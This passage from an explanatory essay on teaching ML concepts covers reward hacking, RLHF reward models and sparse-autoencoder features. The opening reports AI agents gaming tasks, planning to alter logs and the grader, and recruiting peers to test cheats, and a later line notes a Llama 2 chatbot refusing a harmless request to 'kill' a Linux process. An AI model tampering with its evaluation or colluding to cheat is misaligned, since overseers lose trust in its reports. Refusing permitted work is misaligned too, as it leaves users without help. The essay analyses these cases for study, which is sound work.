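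This was clearly task gaming. The plans to alter the logs and the grading resemble reward tampering, but a benchmark score is a reward only if training uses it, and these were evaluations. Whether the tendency came from a misspecified reward depends on how OpenAI trained the models. Wijk and colleagues focused on the evaluations and excluded earlier incidents from training, so we can't tell from their findings.

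The incident looks like reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, since their definition includes graders used in testing. The agents acted on a belief about the scorer, and a false belief led them to do days of unnecessary work. However, some agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that others could learn how to cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to take that risk. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help peers. On the other hand, the recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose.

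The usual advice from Goodhart's law, to use a better measure, would have been risky here. The agents already believed the scorer was stricter than it was, and that belief led them to go after the logs. The more direct repairs are to remove the impossible tasks, isolate the agents properly, and store the scorer and logs out of their reach.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* replies that these behaviors do have a common cause. People want many things from an answer, such as truth, tone and safety. An evaluator has to turn all of them into a single score. If $z$ stands for everything that matters about a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the evaluator computes

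$$e(x,y) = C(z; x,y)$$

where $C$ is a compression that discards information. Responses that differ in important ways can therefore receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks from a checker that reads only the last line.

The survey calls this the proxy compression hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, compression creates blind spots, and optimization pushes the model into them because high scores are easier to get there. Models and evaluators then adapt to each other in ways that often preserve the blind spots. The survey sorts the resulting behavior into four levels, by whether a model exploits surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses in the evaluator, or the surrounding files and logs.

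This is a better principle to teach than the bare slogan, because students can apply it to any evaluator by asking which differences it can't detect. That question helps them identify padding and invented reasoning. It also helps them identify the weaknesses of two filters: the one in Countdown-Code, which couldn't distinguish o4-mini's cheats from its solutions, and the one in the honest-solutions experiment, which didn't check the reasoning.

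The hypothesis is less useful for making predictions. In Countdown-Code, every model faced the same blind spot and the same pressure to exploit it, yet six of the eight that went straight into reinforcement learning never did. The hypothesis doesn't account for how often a model already shows a behavior, so it can't explain why a few leaked cheats made such a difference. In the honest-solutions experiment, the same filter with the same blind spot was followed by more hacking in one run and less in the other. Vaid's agents cheated more after reading one extra sentence, with no training in between.

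The survey's hypothesis fits OpenAI's agents somewhat better. It predicts that more capable models will start to manipulate the evaluator, and then the logs and tests around it. The agents did both. However, impossible tasks prompted many of them to do so, and the hypothesis doesn't identify such tasks as a trigger.

Padding is a full instance of the hypothesis by the standard in the earlier check, because a student can derive both the behavior and the repair from the hypothesis. Countdown-Code is a partial instance, and a lesson that uses it should also mention the leaked examples. The honest-solutions experiment makes a useful exam question, because a student who knows only the hypothesis would predict the same outcome for both runs.

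## RLHF reward models and human values

A score that discards information can still be a good guide if it estimates the right thing. Developers fit a reward model only to raters' choices, although courses often say that it estimates human values.

### What the comparisons determine

The usual formula for predicting those choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

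$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\bigl(r(a) - r(b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. It predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% of the time if it leads by two.

Lambert, in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, derives the training loss from this formula. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

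$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

Only the difference between the two scores appears in the loss. Suppose we add a constant $c(x)$ to every score for one prompt:

$$\bigl[r(x,y_c)+c(x)\bigr] - \bigl[r(x,y_r)+c(x)\bigr] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

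Scores of 103 and 101 therefore fit the data exactly as well as scores of 3 and 1. The comparisons don't determine how good an answer is on its own, or whether it is better than an answer to a different prompt. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer may be wrong and merely better than the alternative. The recorded preference is the same whether the rater picked the less bad of two wrong answers or the better of two excellent ones.

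The missing constant does no harm in ordinary RLHF. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the policy that the training aims at:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But the constant causes problems when someone treats the score as a measure of goodness, for instance by blocking every answer that scores below zero.

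### When raters disagree

Suppose raters compare three answers to one prompt, and 55% rank A over B over C while 45% rank B over C over A. The developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and fit a Bradley-Terry model.

| Pair | Raters who chose the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A wins both of its pairings, but B gets the highest fitted score, with about 1.52 to A's 0.99 and C's 0. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, B has 145 wins, A has 110 and C has 45. Each answer gets only one score, so B's 100 wins against C also raise its score in the comparison with A.

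A policy trained on this reward model will lean toward B, although most raters preferred A. That could be a reasonable outcome, since nobody ranked B last and 45% ranked A last. But the developers didn't choose it, and it depends on which pairs they happened to collect. With the same opinions, the fitted model would have ranked A first if raters had compared A with B five times as often as each of the other pairs.

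*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with equal numbers of comparisons, unlimited data and a model free to assign any scores, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. The result applies to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

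Borda count is also open to tactical voting. If the 55% who like A pretended that B was the worst answer, A would have 110 wins, C would have 100 and B would have 90, so A would come first.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including the information leaves 80% of users 1 point worse off and the other 20% 20 points better off. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

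Siththaranjan and colleagues also found hidden context in real data. Anthropic had collected one set of comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model fitted to the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the jailbreaks, a model fitted to the harmlessness data did so for 4%, and a model fitted to both did so for 25%. The researchers then fitted a model to the combined data that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the 25% to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

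### From a person's values to a score

Pooling is one of several steps between what a person values and the number that a reward model produces:

1. **Instructions.** Companies and their data vendors write detailed guidance for raters. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes the guidance for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, as pages on how to rank answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who follows it is partly reporting OpenAI's priorities. The gap between 52% and 4% in the jailbreak test suggests how much instructions can matter, although the two sets of comparisons probably also differed in their prompts.
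2. **What raters can see.** Raters judge the text on a screen and usually can't check whether the advice in it works. Lambert lists several known biases in the resulting data, including a preference for longer answers, for flattery and for certain opening words. The interface matters too. An early Anthropic one had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, and the researchers then reduced each response to a simple choice. Nobody has studied well how small changes in an interface alter people's choices.
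3. **Choices made on the spot.** Some raters have no settled view about the answers in front of them and have to construct one.
4. **Pooling.** Fitting one score to many raters produces something like a Borda count.
5. **Generalization.** The network must score answers that no rater has seen, and what it learned before the comparisons affects how it does so.

The third and fifth steps have been the subject of new work in 2026.

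### Judgments that change with the wording

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such answers in data collected for AI alignment. On three separate occasions, one rater scored the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

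For their main evidence, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. The prompts come from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

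The researchers then measured each rater's inconsistency, split the raters at the median, and simulated five-person panels that decide by majority vote whether a prompt is harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency here was not random error that cancels out.

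The headline figure of 18.6% may combine two results from the paper's appendix. Of 150 labels, 17 (11%) flipped when only the consistent raters voted, and another 11 flipped when only the inconsistent raters voted. Together these make 28, or nearly 19%.

Li and colleagues also deliberately over-sampled borderline prompts. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a few votes can easily change the majority. The majority would probably flip less often in ordinary data.

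The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme will therefore look inconsistent, so the removed raters may include some of the most attentive.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, as in many RLHF comparisons. Their results are most worrying for questions about harm and politics, where a teacher is most tempted to say the model has learned people's values.

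Checking that each rater is consistent can't catch every problem. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will look reliable, and the reward model will average two different qualities as if they were one.

### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model by modifying an existing language model to output a single score. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a common presumption that the reward model's only preferences come from the comparisons used to train it. Christian and colleagues tested this presumption and found it wrong.

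Researchers took ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. They also used a list from psychology that separates words about agency (such as "freedom" and "success") from words about communion (such as "love" and "family").

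The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. One developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same comparisons. The Gemma version ranked "Love" highest, and the Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest.

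Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built from. To see how long it lasts, they trained their own pair of reward models with the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

Training on more data, about 100,000 comparisons from another source, largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

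One-word answers are an unusual test, and how a reward model scores single words may matter little when it compares two explanations of a tax form. Still, the scores differed even though the raters were the same, so at least part of the score came from something other than the raters.

### Accurate predictions and useful rewards

Even a reward model that predicts raters' judgments well may be a poor thing to optimize. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem objective mismatch. The term comes from research on agents that learn a model of their environment, where a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions. In RLHF, a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, and a higher reward score doesn't guarantee better results in tests or with users. One result is overoptimization. Lambert and Calandra also mention a Llama 2 chatbot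 that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

Reward models reportedly tend to agree with at most 60% to 75% of the comparisons held back for testing. A low figure may reflect disagreement among raters more than a badly trained model. In the example with three answers, no fixed ranking can agree with more than 70% of the comparisons. The ranking that reaches 70% puts A first, while the fitted ranking puts B first and agrees with 67%, so the best fit isn't the most accurate ranking.

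*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that in tasks with several steps, the fitted function isn't a reward at all. For example, an agent might lose 1 point for every step it takes on the way to a goal. Raters watch two clips, each showing two steps. In one clip the agent walks toward the goal, and in the other it walks away. Both clips earn −2 points, so a rater who went by reward alone would see a tie, but most people would prefer the first clip.

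Knox and colleagues think that raters instead judge how good each decision was. In reinforcement learning, the optimal advantage of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from that situation, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest it can expect after taking that action first. Walking toward the goal has an advantage of zero. The two steps in the wrong direction have a combined advantage of −4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. If people choose between clips in this way, the standard procedure fits an approximation of the advantage. In an earlier study by Knox and colleagues, this account fitted people's choices better than summed reward did.

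The difference matters for the "values" reading because an advantage function can guide an agent's next action without showing whether things are going well. The best available action always has an advantage of zero, however good or bad the situation is.

It can also cause problems in training. Adding a constant to the score of every step leaves the fit unchanged, as long as the clips are equally long. But if the task can vary in length, a positive constant encourages the agent to avoid finishing, and a negative one encourages it to stop early. Chatbot developers usually avoid this problem because they treat each response as a complete task. Knox and colleagues show that both interpretations then lead to the same algorithm. They would lead to different ones if developers trained on whole conversations. The 2024 experiments used small simulated grids and computer-generated choices, and Knox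 and colleagues don't claim that their account describes every human preference.

### Where the "values" reading comes from

The idea that one number can express what a person wants is older than AI. Lambert and colleagues trace it to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh both how good an outcome is and how probable it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed this way, and Frank Ramsey put the idea into mathematical form in an essay published in 1931. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, a single utility function can represent them. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

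This theorem is the main justification for fitting one score to people's choices, but Lambert argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF. The theorem also covers only one person's preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine the rankings of everyone in a group while meeting a few basic standards of fairness.

RLHF's methods for maximizing a score came mainly from control engineering and reinforcement learning, where a designer normally supplies the reward, as in a game with fixed rules. In those fields, "value" means expected future reward. Lambert and colleagues warn that people confuse this meaning with the moral one.

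Alignment researchers joined the two lines of work. They were already studying value learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from observed behavior. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed learned reward models as a route to alignment, and claimed that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people supplied enough feedback. On that view, a reward model can learn whatever values people express through their feedback. Lambert and Calandra still describe the reward model conceptually as "a representation of human values", while noting that in practice it is a target for optimization.

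Lambert and colleagues prefer the name "reward model" because it describes how developers use the model and doesn't suggest an accurate picture of human values. (Teachers should take the loss from Lambert's lecture, though, because the 2023 paper prints it with the chosen and rejected scores swapped.)

### The sense in which it holds

The best defense of the "values" reading is a theorem from the same paper that showed what goes wrong with pooling. Suppose all raters want the same thing on average, but each choice also reflects some random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Enough comparisons will then recover the order of what raters value, even if individual raters are quite unreliable.

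People's judgments overlap a good deal. In the PluriHarms data, features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' own traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Comparisons are a practical way to collect this shared judgment, because people can often recognize the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written either. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, more comparisons usually reduced the influence of the base model.

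The theorem's conditions don't hold when errors are biased in one direction, as they were in Ghafouri and colleagues' results, or when groups of raters want different things. By the earlier check, a reward model therefore partly counts as value learning. Its scores are evidence of which answers to the same prompt these raters prefer under these instructions. This evidence is strongest where most people would agree which answer is better.

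A student who has learned that the reward model contains human values may notice that the college chatbot rarely mentions Pell Grants and conclude that people don't value the information. If that seems wrong, the student will probably say that the model needs more comparisons to learn people's values properly. But more comparisons from the same users would only reinforce the reward model's existing ranking. The developers need to find out which users made which choices, and how much the information matters to the ones who want it.

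## Sparse-autoencoder latents and a network's features

A teacher who calls the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the features of a network can overstate what the SAE has learned, much as calling a reward model's scores "human values" overstates what its developers fitted. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for general readers, describes the method as uncovering how a model represents ideas such as friendship or Paris. The method may sometimes do that, but training only pushes an SAE to rebuild activations from a few units at a time, and many different sets of units can do this about equally well.

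### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes in a list of activations $x$, such as the 2,304 numbers that describe one word at a given layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The encoder turns this into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

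The $W$s are learned weights, the $b$s are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction in the space of the network's activations. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's activation and adds the results.

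In the traditional design, training minimizes the loss

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Developers fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lengthen the directions and shrink the activations, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

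Neither term depends on what the network later does with $x$. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels a latent by reading the passages that activate it most and describing what they have in common.

### Why superposition made the method attractive

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of a neuron.

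Two neurons can represent three concepts. Their activations form a plane, and each concept is assigned a direction in it, at 120 degrees to the other two. When one concept is present at strength 1, its direction gives a reading of 1 and the other two give −0.5, so ignoring negative readings picks out the right concept. Each neuron helps represent at least two of the concepts, so each looks polysemantic. The scheme only works if concepts are rarely present together. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel out and both neurons read zero.

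If a network's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, an SAE has the right form to model them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe the method's premise as the belief that if the reconstruction is good and sparse, the decoder's directions will align with the network's own.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Writers use "feature" for at least three things, which a passage of German text can illustrate:

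- A property of the input. The text is in German, and anyone who knows the language can check this without opening the network.
- A direction in activation space. Activations for German text lie farther along this direction than activations for English text.
- A variable that the network computes with. Later layers read it in order to choose German words, and changing it changes their choice.

A latent's label is a claim about which property of the input it represents, and its decoder supplies a direction in activation space. Showing that the network uses that property takes experiments on the network, because a network can carry information that no later layer uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines features as "interpretable properties of the input computed by the model", which covers the property and its computation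 but not whether later layers use it. The paper's glossary defines a latent more cautiously, as something the SAE has learned, which is a good reason to say "latent" in class.

### How the penalty chooses the unit

The sparsity penalty can produce a latent that has an accurate label but matches no variable in the network. Suppose a network represents color and shape separately, with perpendicular unit vectors $r$ for red and $t$ for triangle. A red triangle then produces the activation $x = r + t$.

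An SAE with one latent for red and one for triangle can rebuild $x$ exactly by setting both to 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. Another SAE has a single "red triangle" latent, whose direction is $(r+t)/\sqrt{2}$ because its length must also be 1. This SAE rebuilds $x$ exactly with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41.

The encoder can keep this latent at zero for everything except a red triangle by using the weights $\sqrt{2}(r+t)$ and the offset $-\sqrt{2}$. A red triangle then produces $2\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, while a red circle or a blue triangle produces $\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{2} = 0$.

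The combined latent lowers the penalty by 29%, but an SAE needs more latents to cover every combination than to cover each property separately. With three colors and three shapes, it needs nine latents instead of six. Leask and colleagues use a similar example to explain why larger SAEs would tend to learn combinations.

All nine labels would be accurate, since each latent is active for exactly one kind of object. But this network has no variable for red triangles. If a student tries to make it ignore red by switching off the "red triangle" latent, it will still react to red circles and red squares.

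### Comparing small and large SAEs

Leask and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If SAEs found a network's basic units, a large enough SAE should find all of them, and none of its latents should break down into simpler ones.

To find what small SAEs lack, the researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. The cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, roughly separated the two cases. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

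Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where that latent was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger SAE's. So the smallest SAE was missing some things altogether, not just grouping them more coarsely.

To see whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent's description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

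This is good evidence that the direction for Einstein overlaps with simpler ones, but weaker evidence about how the network computes. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and its sparsity constraint partly determines which parts it finds. The network may well have a variable for Einstein whose direction happens to point partly toward "scientist". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives the one right set of units, and they are uncertain whether such a set exists.

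### Different seeds and untrained networks

Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

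For a small model, Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The disagreement depends on the SAEs' design. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier researchers had found overlaps above 90% with smaller L1 SAEs. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding latents reduced it.

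Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable latents matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but they aren't just noise. For instance, different SAEs can find the same plane and describe it with different pairs of directions. The days of the week may be an example, since Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's activations for them form a cycle, which doesn't fit on a single line. Anthropic has written that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions. But a student who takes each latent for a separate feature would count two features in one SAE and two different ones in the next, even though both pairs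 describe the same plane.

SAEs can also find plausible latents in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and several other methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent responses to emotion because it didn't correct for running many tests at once.

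One possible reason is that text itself has sparse structure, and a random network preserves some of it. A latent in such a network could still track a real property of the text. It would be a feature in the first sense, but the network would not have learned to use it.

### Tests with known answers and random parts

Nobody has a list of a real network's features to compare with an SAE's latents. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active much more often than others, as seems to happen in real networks. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at once.

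Each of the four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. When Korznikov and colleagues made every direction equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, and another type, BatchTopK, recovered three. Recovery was therefore possible, at least in this simpler setting, but it depended heavily on the SAE's design. The researchers left out the correlations between features that real networks have, and they expect those correlations would make recovery harder.

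They then asked whether the usual tests can tell a good SAE from a poor one. Using Gemma-2-2B, they compared normal SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near random values. One test, sparse probing, uses a single latent to detect a topic or sentiment. Another, causal editing, checks whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK:

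| Version | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with its decoder kept close to its starting values also had labels nearly as accurate as the normal SAE's, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

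The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the constrained latents still had considerable room to learn. "Close to its random start" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a random one, so a latent under this limit can still turn until its similarity to any direction it needs is about 0.6. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers that reachable similarity to about 0.3, yet the editing score fell only slightly, to 0.68. With the decoder fully frozen, the score fell to 0.55. The tests do detect some learning, but much less than people have often assumed.

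### Latents labeled "reasoning"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the label "reasoning features", which researchers often give to the latents whose activity differs most between worked solutions and ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "let". Ma and colleagues chose the top 100 latents this way for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then tried to prove the label wrong.

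They first inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activate each latent into ordinary web text. In each combination, this raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the latents, counting small effects. For the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, the share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%.

For 248 of the latents that passed, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent was detecting and wrote counterexamples. It had up to ten rounds to produce non-reasoning text that strongly activated the latent and rewordings of real reasoning that barely activated it. One recurring trigger was an opening such as "Let's break down". None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

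This standard is demanding, because ten rounds of deliberate attack might find exceptions to almost any detector. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many latents, or that some latents may mix reasoning with verbal cues. Still, the result shows that the usual way of choosing these latents is not enough to justify the label.

They also explain why an SAE might capture a cue such as "wait" rather than the reasoning itself. When decoder directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty reduces every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than this to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the reduction is 0.25, so a cue that always lies along one direction with strength 1 keeps an activation of 0.75. Reasoning varies much more from one text to the next. If it has the same total strength but is spread over 100 directions, each activation is only about 0.1 before the reduction,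 and most are set to zero. By Ma and colleagues' theorem, on average at most about 1.4% of the reasoning's squared strength remains.

### The case for latents

SAEs can be useful even if their latents aren't unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For example, the SAE with nine combined latents is better for finding every red triangle in a set of pictures.

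The most striking evidence for latents comes from steering, or adding a latent's direction to the activations while the network runs. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* describes the best-known case, in which Anthropic kept a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent artificially high and the resulting version of Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* reports that steering meaningfully changed that model's output with little loss of performance.

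Steering shows that a direction affects what the network does, which a label alone can't, but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction as a single variable. In the example with colors and shapes, adding the "red triangle" direction would make the network act as if it saw a red triangle. This would seem to confirm the label, even though the network has only separate variables for red and triangle.

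A large effect can also mean that steering has damaged the model. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 with its top "reasoning" latent, the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, dropped from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Their abstract describes the changes from steering as minimal, which is true of only one of the three latents they tried.

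### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether SAEs were needed. In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped publish. In one famous circuit, an image model seemed to store a car concept across unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination.

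A "neuron pole" is a neuron's positive or negative side, taken separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. Jobs that seem unrelated often have a shared history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

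Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested short descriptions of neurons in a related model. A judge given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage when the alternative was random text. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

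In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), work from a fellowship program at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods.

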